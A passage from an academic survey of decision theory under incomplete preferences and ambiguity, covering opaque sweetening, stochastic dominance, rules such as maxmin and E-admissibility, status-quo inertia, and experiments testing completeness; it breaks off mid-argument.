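Going by the chances has an awkward consequence too. Suppose the agent can buy the larger box for $2.50 or roll a die. If it shows 1, she gets the regular box; otherwise, she gets the larger box for free. Rolling will probably save her $2.50, and even on a 1 she gets a holiday she doesn't rank below the one she would have bought. But rolling gives her an average of only $16.67 on top of the holiday, whereas buying gives her $17.50 for certain, with the same even chance of each holiday. If she is risk-neutral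 and goes by the chances, she has to buy. Doody thinks people who accept this need to explain it. Perhaps the $2.50 is best seen as an insurance premium against a one-in-six chance of missing out on the $20. She has no reason to expect a more attractive holiday if she does miss out.

### Going by the chances

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that an agent should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when she can't rank all the prizes. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it gives a higher chance. The larger box dominates the other in this sense. Both boxes give an even chance of something at least as good as skiing, and likewise for the beach, but only the larger one gives any chance of skiing with $20.

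The definition needs repair when preferences are incomplete. In an example Lederman discusses, someone can rank two bundles of fruit only if one contains at least as much of everything as the other. One lottery gives her two apples and two oranges with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise. Another gives her equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or two of each. The first lottery passes the original test, although it has a 30% chance of giving her less than the second ever could. The repaired test pairs portions of the first lottery with equally probable portions of the second. In every pair, the first lottery's portion must give something at least as good as the second's, and in at least one pair it must give something better. The larger box still passes, because we can match skiing with skiing and the beach with the beach.

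Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to two arguments for reasoning state by state. The first is that the agent may adopt the attitude she would have if she knew how the coin had landed, which is no preference for the larger box. But this kind of deference doesn't work in general. Suppose one gamble gives her sugar on heads and another gives her sugar on tails. She knows she won't be indifferent once she sees the coin, yet she should be indifferent now.

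The second argument is that gambles matter only for the prizes they lead to, so she should ignore any state in which she has no preference between the prizes. Francis and Gustafsson show that this produces cycles. Let A⁺ be a slightly better version of A, suppose she ranks neither against B, and let a die decide the prize.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A⁺ | B | A |
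| Q | A | A⁺ | B |
| R | B | A | A⁺ |

P gives a better prize than Q on 1 or 2, and she has no preference between their prizes on the other numbers. If states where she has no preference count for nothing, she would prefer P to Q, and likewise Q to R and R to P. The Never Worse Principle is weaker than this rule and doesn't produce the cycle by itself, but its supporters can no longer defend it by saying that such states count for nothing.

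Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at what the agent likes about each prize. Whatever attracts her to skiing favours the larger box on heads and the regular box on tails, with equal force. The same goes for the beach, with heads and tails swapped. These reasons cancel out, leaving only the $20 as a reason to prefer one box.

They also have a proof that, unlike Doody's, never gives her two prizes at once. Suppose she can't rank an apple against an orange, but prefers either to poison. A gamble gives her an apple in the first of three equally likely states, an orange in the second and poison in the third. She swaps the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, then the poison with the apple. Each swap exchanges a fruit with poison between two equally likely states, so she should be indifferent to each. She ends up with an orange, an apple and poison, and by transitivity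 she should be indifferent between this gamble and the original. Both give her poison in the third state, so by the sure-thing principle she should be indifferent to exchanging the apple and the orange between two equally likely states, even though she can't rank them.

I find these arguments convincing enough to give up the Never Worse Principle.

 An agent who does so can take the $20, and she keeps both transitivity and stochastic dominance without having to rank the two holidays.

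### A preference without a preferred prize

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a harder puzzle, because it doesn't depend on which prize comes with which state. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks and wants more of both. She can't rank keeping what she has against trading two matchsticks for four marbles, or against trading two marbles for four matchsticks. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these two trades she makes.

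On average, the game gains her one marble and one matchstick, and she would gladly accept both as a gift. She also values each item linearly and has no special liking for risk, so it seems she should prefer the game to what she has. But she doesn't prefer either of its outcomes to what she has, so it is hard to see why she would prefer the game. This second argument relies on a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

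Mira could accept Negative Dominance by denying that a lottery is always worth its average. But Lederman shows that Negative Dominance also conflicts with independence, even if she values lotteries at their average only when they involve a single kind of item. In the proof, (4, −2) means four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is worth the same to her as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles. By independence, so is a four-way lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
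2. Improve two of the results, from (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and from (0, −4) to (4, −4). She now prefers the lottery to no change.
3. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is worth (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is worth (4, −2).
4. By independence, the improved lottery is worth the same as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she must prefer the Hard Game to no change, contrary to Negative Dominance.

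Negative Dominance is compatible with taking the $20 in Hare's puzzle, because skiing with $20 is better than skiing without it, even though the two outcomes never occur in the same state. Lederman accepts that verdict and uses Mira's case to argue further against the Never Worse Principle. Suppose she can choose between two bets on a coin toss. With the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. With the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. On average, the first gains her nothing and the second gains her one marble. But she can't rank their results on heads, or their results on tails, so the Never Worse Principle allows her to choose the first.

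Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better than the average in both respects. It seems reasonable to prefer the fixed package to the toss even if she can't rank it against either of the toss's possible outcomes.

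This is a good example, but a supporter of Negative Dominance can reply that the employee will never receive the average package. She will get either a lot of money or a lot of holiday, and she has said that she doesn't rank the fixed package above either.

Lederman proves that one can keep Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and transitivity by giving up independence. In this theory, a lottery is worth its average if the agent can rank all its outcomes against one another. Mira then prefers a coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) to no change, but she needn't prefer the Hard Game to no change, even though it has the same average as the coin toss. One strange consequence of the theory is that she is indifferent between no change and each half of the four-way lottery in step 1, but not between no change and the whole lottery. Lederman acknowledges that such failures of independence need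 a new justification, since the usual explanations, which appeal to risk aversion, don't fit them.

### When the agent can rank every sure outcome

Mira can't rank some outcomes even when she knows exactly what she would get. The agent with the bet on E can rank all her possible outcomes, because they are all sums of money.

If an agent's ranking of the final outcomes is complete, then g's outcome is at least as good as f's whenever she doesn't prefer f's. The Never Worse Principle then requires only that she be permitted not to prefer f if g's outcome is at least as good in every state. Negative Dominance requires only that she not prefer f if g's worst outcome is at least as good as f's best. The unanimity rule satisfies both because, in either case, g's expected utility is at least as high as f's under every prior.

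The arguments therefore apply to gaps that come purely from ambiguity only if we count the bet itself as a prize. Suppose a coin decides which of two boxes contains the bet on E and which contains a sure 50, and the larger box also contains 1. Under a prior that gives E probability p, the larger box is worth 50p + 26 and the regular box 50p + 25. So the unanimity rule favours the larger box, even though she can't rank the contents of the two boxes whichever way the coin lands.

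This doesn't violate the Never Worse Principle, because the coin isn't the only source of uncertainty. A full description of the states also includes whether E occurs. If the bet is in the larger box and E occurs, that box pays 101 and the regular one pays 50, so the regular box is sometimes worse and the principle doesn't apply.

### A coin toss between opposite bets

The closest parallel to the Hard Game is a fair coin that chooses between the bet on E and the opposite bet.

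| | E occurs | E doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: the bet on E | 100 | 0 |
| Tails: the opposite bet | 0 | 100 |

Under a prior of p, the coin toss is worth ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50. Since p drops out, every prior from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the same value, and the unanimity rule ranks the toss above a sure 45. But each bet alone is worth between 30 and 70, depending on the prior, so she doesn't rank either above a sure 45.

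Negative Dominance allows this preference, because the toss might pay 100. Manzini and Mariotti studied a stronger axiom for lotteries, under which if f is unranked against g, and f′ against g′, then a mixture of f and f′ is unranked against the same mixture of g and g′. This axiom would forbid the preference if we extended it to bets like these. Lederman points out that it also conflicts with stochastic dominance in cases like Hare's, which is a good reason to doubt it.

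The preference is still odd, because she prefers the coin toss to 45 but would not prefer either resulting bet to 45. She also knows that her preference will disappear as soon as she sees how the coin landed, much like Mark's preference for betting on heads in White's puzzle. If someone then offers her 44 for whichever bet she holds, her preferences alone don't prevent her from accepting and ending up with less than the 45 she gave up. She would need something like Thornley's policy to rule that out.

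However, she can also read the table by columns. Whether or not E occurs, the toss gives her an even chance of 100. She is risk-neutral, so that chance is worth 50 to her, which is better than 45. To reject the preference, she would have to deny this simple dominance argument or hold that it matters whether the coin lands before or after E is settled.

The columns seem a better guide than the rows. She has a definite preference in each column, where she compares a known chance with a sure sum, but none in either row, where she compares an ambiguous bet with a sure sum. It isn't obvious why two missing preferences should outweigh two definite ones.

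Hedging also explains the preference. Each bet's chance of winning might be as low as 0.3, so she doesn't rank either above 45. With the coin toss, her chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Under every prior, at least one of the two bets is worth 50 or more, and the priors differ only in which one.

Lederman considers a similar explanation for Mira, that at least one of the trades is definitely better for her than no change, although it is indefinite which. Lederman thinks this has limited appeal, because many people who accept incomplete preferences also think neither trade need be better. That reservation doesn't apply to the urn, because it contains a definite number of winning balls, and if she knew the number, she could rank both bets against 45.

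The arithmetic is otherwise the same as in the Hard Game. Compared with a sure 45, the bet on E gains 55 if E occurs and loses 45 if it doesn't, and the opposite bet does the reverse, so their average gain is 5 whether or not E occurs. But when Mira trades, she both gains matchsticks and loses marbles, whereas the agent with the bet on E receives only the payment for the state that occurs. So even someone who thinks that Mira may refuse the Hard Game can accept that this agent should prefer the coin toss to 45. The preference looks like a reasonable effect of hedging, though it lasts only until she sees how the coin lands.

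Completeness wouldn't remove the oddity. An agent who follows the maxmin rule ranks 45 above both bets but below a coin toss between them. Under the justifiability rule, 45 ties with each bet, and the toss is still strictly better. This is harder to defend than the same pattern under the unanimity rule, because the agent holds that 45 is at least as good as either bet, whereas an agent who follows the unanimity rule doesn't rank 45 against either one. An agent with a single prior avoids the pattern because she values at least one of the bets at 50 or more, and so prefers it to 45.

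## How to choose when the ranking fails

Under the unanimity rule, an agent can't rank the bet on E, the opposite bet and a sure 45 against one another. If someone offers her all three, she still has to take one. Maximality, E-admissibility and the maxmin rule each permit a different set of choices.

### Three rules for one menu

Maximality, the most permissive of these rules, allows her to choose any option unless another has a higher expected utility under every prior. The statistician Peter Walley endorsed it in 1991. No option on this menu beats another under every prior, so she may take any of the three.

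*On indeterminate probabilities* (Levi 1974) introduced E-admissibility, which lets her choose an option only if at least one of her priors makes it the best on the whole menu. Under any prior, the values of the two bets add up to 100, so the better one is worth at least 50, which is more than the sure 45. She must therefore take one of the bets.

The maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, compares the options by their lowest expected utility. This is 30 for each bet and 45 for the sure sum, so under this rule she has to take the sure sum.

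| Option | Value over her priors | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if E | 30 to 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| 100 if not E | 30 to 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| A sure 45 | 45 | Allowed | Rejected | Chosen |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use almost the same menu to separate the rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. They also point out that all three rules maximise expected utility when there is a single prior, and that with several priors, all three reject an option that another beats under every prior. None of the rules can lead an agent into a sure loss through bets she is required to accept. If a finite set of bets added up to a sure loss, the total would have a negative expected value under any given prior. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value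 under that prior, so none of the rules would have required her to accept it.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also discusses maximax, which compares options by their highest expected utility. An agent who follows it would take either bet, since each might be worth 70.

### Pairs and whole menus

Maximality compares options only in pairs. If the sure sum were 55 instead of 45, it would still be unranked against each bet, so maximality would still allow all three options. But 55 is the best option under every prior between 0.45 and 0.55, whereas 45 was not the best under any. E-admissibility therefore allows the 55 but not the 45. Levi (1999) uses two menus with this structure in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* to argue that maximality discards relevant information.

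Under the justifiability rule, an agent can justify taking 45 over the bet on E with a prior of 0.3 for E, and taking 45 over the opposite bet with a prior of 0.7 for E. No single prior justifies taking 45 over both. If she thinks that one prior should support her whole choice, she has to use E-admissibility for larger menus. She may then take 45 when either bet is the only alternative, but not when both bets are available, so her preferences between pairs no longer determine what she may choose.

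Levi accepts this pattern, although it looks inconsistent and would be for an agent with a single prior. On his view, choosing 45 over one bet doesn't commit her to thinking that 45 is better, only that it is best under some probability she hasn't ruled out. When the second bet is also available, 45 isn't best under any of those probabilities. He compares this to belief. Just as a person shouldn't judge a claim true if she has ruled it out as impossible, she shouldn't choose an option if she has ruled out every probability that would make it best.

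A defender of maximality can reply that the agent has a good reason to take the 45. She knows that one of the bets is worth at least 50 but not which, and the wrong one may be worth only 30. E-admissibility would forbid even a sure 49.99. Levi could answer that someone with a single prior that she can't work out would be in much the same position, and would know that 45 can't be her best option.

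The rules disagree about whether ambiguity can be a reason to choose an option. For Levi, an agent with several priors may evaluate her options by any one of them, just as someone with only that prior would. None of these evaluations includes the caution that favours the 45. Under the maxmin rule she must act on that caution, while under maximality she may act on it or ignore it. Anyone who thinks the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn are reasonable because those bets have known chances has some reason to resist Levi's argument.

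The disagreement about the 45 disappears if she can let a fair coin choose between the bets. The coin toss is worth 50 under every prior, so all three rules then reject the 45. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility allow the same options if the menu contains every mixture of its members and the set of priors includes its boundary. Levi thinks such menus are the exception. If every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

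### Staying with the status quo

Bewley supplemented the unanimity rule with an inertia assumption, under which an agent gives up the status quo only for something she prefers to it. If she already holds one of the three options on the menu, she keeps it, but if she holds none of them, the assumption doesn't help her choose.

Inertia leads to a gap between buying and selling prices. Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, describe the principle as a refusal to trade unless the trade raises expected utility under every prior. Suppose the agent has only cash, and someone quotes a price q for the bet on E. Her expected gains are:

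- 100p − q if she buys the bet. This is positive under every prior from 0.3 to 0.7 only if q is below 30.
- q − 100p if she sells the bet, which means paying out 100 if E occurs. This is positive under every prior only if q is above 70.

A trader thinks the probability of an event lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and she can buy or sell a bet that pays 100 if it occurs. If she trades only when every probability in that range favors trading, she does nothing at any price from 30 to 70. With a single prior of 0.5, she would buy at any price below 50 and sell at any price above it. The range of prices at which she does nothing is 100 times as wide as her range of probabilities, so more ambiguity means less trade.

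Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, turn this into a general test. It compares the largest sum one could deduct from act f while keeping it at least as good as g with the smallest sum one would have to deduct from f to make g at least as good. If f is the bet on E and g is getting nothing, these sums are 30 and 70. Chambers et al. prove that preferences are complete exactly when the two sums are equal for every pair of acts. Their proof assumes transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, but not independence.

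A gap between the prices doesn't by itself establish incompleteness. An agent who follows the maxmin rule and starts with cash won't trade at a price q between 30 and 70 either, because the lowest expected value is 30 − q if she buys and q − 70 if she sells. But if she already owns the bet, she values it at 30 and will sell it for anything more, whereas an agent with inertia holds out for more than 70.

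The choice of rule has large effects on insurance. Suppose E is a wet summer. One farmer's crop is worth 100 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, and another farmer's crop is the reverse. If they pool, each gets 50 for certain. Under the maxmin rule, each farmer values her own crop at 30 and agrees to pool. Under the unanimity rule with inertia, both refuse, because each has a prior under which her own crop is worth 70.

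These farmers are risk-neutral, but somewhat risk-averse farmers can also refuse to pool. If utility is the square root of money, a farmer's own crop has an expected utility of at most 7 and a sure 50 has a utility of about 7.07, so they pool. If their priors ran from 0.25 to 0.75, the crop's expected utility could be as high as 7.5, and each would refuse to pool completely, though they would still agree to a smaller exchange. Dana and Riedel find the same pattern in a general model of risk-averse agents whose total wealth is certain. The agents insure fully against events with known probabilities, but when ambiguity is large enough they don't insure fully against ambiguous events, and the market for ambiguous claims can break down altogether. Maxmin agents who share at least one prior insure fully against both kinds of event.

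No trade would be better for both risk-neutral farmers under every prior, because under any prior they share, one farmer's expected gain is the other's expected loss. An economist who dropped the inertia assumption still couldn't predict what the farmers would do instead. Dana and Riedel show that any equilibrium in which each person acts on one prior from her set is also an equilibrium for people with incomplete preferences. There are usually infinitely many such equilibria, and inertia is one way to narrow them down.

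### Missing a better swap

Under inertia, an agent who holds 60 will not swap it for the bet, so she never goes on to swap the bet for 40. For the same reason, an agent who holds 40 can get stuck there, as in Wentworth and Lorell's argument, even if a dealer would swap her 40 for the bet and then the bet for a sure 60.

Even if she knows about both offers and plans to accept them, she won't make the second swap if she follows the inertia rule. After the first swap, the bet is her new status quo, and 60 isn't better than the bet under every prior. If she foresees this, she refuses the first swap.

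She can avoid the problem by comparing each option with the 40 she started with. At the second offer, the 60 is better than 40 under every prior and the bet isn't, so she takes the 60. But her choice then depends on something she no longer has, as it does under Thornley's policy, so this version of inertia also conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

If the second offer comes as a surprise, she misses the 60 whichever version she follows. That is bad luck rather than bad reasoning, since someone who swaps freely between unranked options could just as easily go from 60 down to 40 through surprise offers. A more serious weakness is that the status quo is often an accident. Two agents with the same priors and values may make opposite choices forever because one inherited the bet and the other inherited 45.

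### Completing the ranking

An agent who doesn't want her choices to depend on what she happens to hold can complete her ranking. Gilboa and colleagues pair the unanimity ranking with a complete ranking that determines what she chooses. They call a preference in the unanimity ranking objectively rational, because she can convince others that it is right, and one in the complete ranking subjectively rational, because others can't convince her that it is wrong.

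Two conditions connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an act g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act x, then x is subjectively at least as good as g.

The bet on E shows how these conditions lead to the maxmin rule.

1. The bet is objectively at least as good as any sure sum up to 30. By Consistency, it is subjectively at least as good too.
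2. The bet is not objectively at least as good as any sum above 30, because it is worth only 30 under the lowest prior. By Caution, every such sum is subjectively at least as good as the bet.
3. By continuity, she is subjectively indifferent between the bet and a sure 30.

The same steps work for any act, so each act is subjectively equivalent to a constant act whose utility equals the original act's lowest expected utility. She can then rank any two acts by comparing these constant acts. The theorem also assumes that her subjective preferences are complete and transitive and that mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change how she ranks them. If she always strictly prefers the constant act in cases covered by Caution, completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough.

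Her choices now satisfy completeness and transitivity, but not full independence. Gilboa and colleagues think independence has less appeal here because of hedging. She may rank the bet on E and the bet against E equally, yet reasonably prefer a half-and-half mixture of them because it removes the ambiguity. Mixing two options with a constant act never hedges either one, so she has no similar reason to change her ranking.

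Consistency is more convincing than Caution. Without Consistency, she would sometimes choose against a preference that she could prove to others. Caution is far more demanding, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove her wrong whether she prefers a sure 31 or the bet, but Caution requires her to choose the sure sum in every such case.

If she drops Caution but keeps the other maxmin axioms, she can choose with a smaller set of priors than the one behind her objective preferences. For example, she might use the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and value the bet at 40. If she also accepts independence, the set shrinks to a single prior and she maximises expected utility, although she can't defend her choice of prior to others. So an agent can have incomplete judgements and still make choices that satisfy every standard axiom. The need to choose doesn't by itself require the dislike of ambiguity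 that Caution adds.

### A free look at a coin

Giving up independence causes trouble when the agent learns something between two choices. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her the bet on E if a coin lands heads and the opposite bet if it lands tails. The coin has landed, but she hasn't seen it. Someone offers her 44 for the ticket, and she may look at the coin before she answers.

If she doesn't look, the ticket is worth 50 under every prior, so she keeps it. If she looks, she learns which of the two bets she holds. Each has a lowest value of 30, so she sells the ticket for 44 either way. Before looking, the best plan by her own standards was to keep the ticket however the coin landed. She abandons that plan after looking, so her preferences are dynamically inconsistent.

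| What she does | Prior of 0.3 | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ticket without looking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Looks, then chooses by that prior | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| Looks, then chooses by the maxmin rule | 44 | 44 | 44 |

An agent who acted on any one of these priors would either want to look or be indifferent. With a prior of 0.7, she would keep the bet on E, which is worth 70, and sell the opposite bet for 44, for an average of 57. This illustrates the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result, roughly that free information never has a negative expected value for someone with a single prior. But the maxmin agent would pay up to 6 not to look, because she would act on the prior of 0.3 after heads and the prior of 0.7 after tails, and so undervalue her ticket either way.

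Schervish and colleagues also warn that theories that give up independence in this way are incoherent in some sequences of decisions. The agent can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. She can foresee what she will do and avoid the information. She can stick to her plan and keep the ticket, even though she now prefers 44. Or she can drop some of her priors after looking so that keeping the ticket seems best, but then her beliefs about E depend on which offers she has received.

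In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein based their criticism of theories of ambiguity aversion on such behaviour. They argued that if the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn are rational, it must also be rational to avoid free information or to let sunk costs affect one's decisions, which most economists would call absurd. They explained Ellsberg's results as a misapplied rule of thumb. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so people learn to be wary, and they stay wary even in an experiment where the odds aren't rigged.

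Marciano Siniscalchi replied that avoiding information can be a sensible way to commit oneself. The agent avoids learning how the coin landed because she wants to stop her later self from selling the ticket, not because she dislikes knowing the result. This explains her behaviour but doesn't fully justify her preferences, since they are the only reason she needs protection from herself. If a rule makes someone pay to avoid a harmless fact, that counts against the rule, even if she is responding intelligently to the problem it creates.

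In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories don't show that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational agent should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Such choices depend on the context and may violate the usual consistency conditions, as E-admissibility does when a second bet rules out the 45. If the agent insists on consistent choices anyway, ambiguity aversion emerges as what he calls a "semi-rational" response. On this view, it is a mistake to demand a single ranking that covers every menu.

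An agent who leaves her ranking incomplete and follows Bewley's inertia doesn't have to avoid the coin. She already holds the ticket, and after a look, 44 is no better than the bet under at least one prior, so she keeps the ticket. The look neither helps nor harms her. Without inertia or a similar policy she might sell, so the unanimity rule alone doesn't restore Good's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele have shown that the result can, in one sense, be partly rescued for agents with several priors. In this example, then, the agent does worse by completing her ranking with Caution than by leaving it incomplete and keeping what she has.

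### Confidence and stakes

So far the agent has used the same set of priors for every decision. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, lets the set depend on how much is at stake. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions, and nine of 15 draws have been black. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is worth taking if the probability of black is above 0.4. Someone might accept this bet after only 15 draws but have no preference about the same bet with every amount multiplied by 100,000.

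Hill represents the decision maker's beliefs by a nested family of sets of priors. A larger set supports fewer conclusions, but she holds them with more confidence. The stakes of a choice determine which set she applies the unanimity rule to. For the bet on E, she might use only the prior of 0.5 when a few pennies are at stake, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 for a day's wages, and the full range from 0.3 to 0.7 for her savings.

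Her preferences can then violate transitivity as well as completeness. She may prefer each additional small bet to stopping where she is, up to 100,000 bets, and still have no preference between taking all of them and taking none. Hill weakens transitivity so that it can fail only by leaving two options unranked, which means her preferences never form a cycle. This relaxation is mild, and the reason for it, that a large decision needs better evidence than a small one, seems sound.

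When she has to choose anyway, she can respect her confidence by applying the maxmin rule to the set of priors that fits the stakes. Or she can go on hunches, using the smallest set for every decision even if she has little confidence in it. If that set contains a single prior, she maximises expected utility.

Respecting confidence can bring back strict cycles. In Hill's example, there are two states, and the stakes depend on the worst payoff in the pair of options being compared. When neither option can lead to a loss, the agent uses a probability of 0.6 for the first state. When she might lose 2,000, she uses the range from 0.4 to 0.8 instead.

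| Option | First state | Second state | Value at low stakes | Lowest value at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 4,100 | −2,000 | Not used | 440 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

Any comparison with B has high stakes, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But A and C can't lead to a loss, so she compares them at low stakes and prefers C to A. The Upfront Money Pump works on her, because a payment of 1 doesn't change any of these preferences. Hill shows that she can avoid the problem by giving each option its own stakes instead of letting the stakes depend on the pair. In this example, C is then worth 600, A 500 and B 440, whatever the other options are.

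### From choices back to judgements

One can also start with complete but intransitive choices and ask which of them reflect a stable preference. In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) treats intransitivity as a sign that the agent sometimes chooses by mistake. He keeps a preference for x over y only if no third option conflicts with it. More precisely, for every option z, if z is at least as good as x, then z must be at least as good as y, and if y is at least as good as z, then x must be at least as good as z. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the same condition to recover an agent's judgements from her choices.

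Nishimura proves that if preferences follow the justifiability rule, their transitive core is the unanimity ranking with the same utility function and priors. For the agent with the bet on E, the core keeps her preference for 60 over 40 but leaves the bet unranked against either amount.

The result gives an adviser a reason to treat the agent's justifiable choices as incomplete judgements, but it doesn't show that her ties were mistakes. Nishimura assumes that the agent's true preferences are transitive, so someone who thinks considered judgements can be intransitive would reject the method.

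*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok 2018) uses both relations to choose from a menu. The agent first removes every option that is strictly worse than another in her incomplete but secure ranking. She then finds the smallest group of remaining options such that her complete ranking strictly prefers each member to everything outside the group, and she may choose any member. If her secure ranking follows the unanimity rule and her complete ranking follows the justifiability rule, she may take the bet on E, the opposite bet or the sure 45, as she may under maximality.

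## Do people violate the axioms under ambiguity?

An experimenter can't observe a preferential gap directly. If someone must take either the bet on E or a sure 40, her choice looks the same whether she preferred that option, was indifferent or had no view. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume that preferences are complete. An experiment that forces every choice can therefore test completeness only indirectly.

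Most experimenters who look for gaps in people's preferences let subjects avoid a direct choice by postponing the decision, keeping what they already have, flipping a coin or answering "I don't know". Someone with a gap might do any of these things, but so might someone who is indifferent, likes to hedge or wants more time to think. The experiments differ mainly in how many of these other explanations they can rule out.

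### Postponing a choice or staying put

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects pay a small cost to wait until a later session to choose between a lottery and a sure sum. Someone who prefers one option, or is indifferent between them, has no reason to wait, since she could choose at once and save the cost. Enough subjects paid for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

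Subjects had to pay to wait, so indifference can't explain why they did, but a wish to keep their options open could. A person with complete preferences might pay to wait because she expects her preferences to change before the next session. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that the conclusion depends on a link between incompleteness and this taste for flexibility. The lotteries also had known probabilities, so any gaps in the subjects' preferences came from their tastes, not from ambiguity.

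Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran a similar experiment with headsets, which involve no lotteries. They forced some subjects to choose and let others pay a little to defer until the end of the session. About 35% of those who could defer did so, and this group made more consistent choices than the forced group. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained most deferring subjects' choices better than complete preferences did. But some subjects in the forced group seemed to learn what they liked as they chose, which suggests that a few of the gaps in preferences existed only because subjects hadn't yet worked out what they liked.

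In a 2017 experiment involving ambiguity, the economist Santiago Sautua gave participants a choice between two gambles, one of which was their status quo, and many kept it. Sautua compared several versions of the task to separate two causes, fear of regret and indecision due to ambiguity, and found that they mattered about equally. Keeping the status quo is therefore only partly a sign of incomplete preferences. Maxmin agents, whose preferences are complete, can also refuse to trade.

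### Leaving the choice to a coin

Cettolin and Riedl offered their subjects two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. In one urn, the number of red balls was known and fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five over 21 decisions. The other urn had an unknown mixture that stayed the same throughout. Subjects picked a winning colour in advance and could win €15 from either urn. In each decision, they could choose an urn or let a fair random device choose for them. One randomly drawn decision counted for payment.

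A subject who gives the unknown urn a single value should use the random device at most once, at the point where the known urn is worth the same. This is true whether the subject maximises expected utility or follows the maxmin rule. About half of the subjects used the device more than once.

The task is good for studying ambiguity because both urns offer the same prize, so a subject doesn't have to weigh a larger prize against a safer one. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) defines the incompleteness of someone's beliefs about an event in much the same way, as the range of known chances of winning that she can't rank against a bet on the event.

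Cettolin and Riedl also checked for carelessness. When they replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the random device more than once. Many subjects still used it more than once when the prize for the unknown urn was raised.

The remaining explanation is hedging. Some theories with complete preferences allow a person to prefer a coin toss between an ambiguous bet and a known lottery to either one alone. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a second experiment that measured how much subjects would pay to randomise. Someone who likes the mixture should be willing to pay something for it, whereas someone who merely can't decide has no reason to. Of the subjects whose choices the standard models couldn't explain, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked to randomise.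 The rest fitted both descriptions. Incomplete preferences are therefore the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all subjects.

Subjects who chose the random device may instead be violating transitivity. The device was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns." Suppose a subject ticks this when the known urn offers a 40% chance and again when it offers 60%. If she means it, she is indifferent between the unknown urn and each of these chances, though she surely prefers 60% to 40%. Her indifference is then intransitive, exactly as under the justifiability rule. Cettolin and Riedl found no sign of intransitive indifference when chances were known or payments certain, but the justifiability rule produces it only under ambiguity. Their results are good evidence that many people violate one of the two axioms, but not that the axiom is completeness.

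### Which shape is larger?

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a stricter test. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto twelve pairs of shapes and let them bet on which shape in each pair was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each pair, a subject answered three questions:

- What known chance of winning the prize is worth as much as a bet on the left shape?
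- What known chance is worth as much as a bet on the right shape?
- Which of the two bets do you want, or with what odds should a random draw pick one?

Subjects could answer the first two questions with a range. If the computer drew a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside that range, a coin flip determined whether the subject got the lottery or the bet.

Ranges can contradict complete preferences even for people who like to hedge. Suppose a subject answers "0.3 to 0.7" to both questions.

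1. At the top of each range, she accepts a coin toss between a bet and a 70% lottery when she could have had the 70% lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, she must regard the coin toss as at least as good.
2. Now let a second coin pick one of these two coin tosses. Half the time she gets the 70% lottery. The other half she gets one of the two bets at random, and since exactly one of them wins, her chance is 50%. Overall, her chance is 60%.
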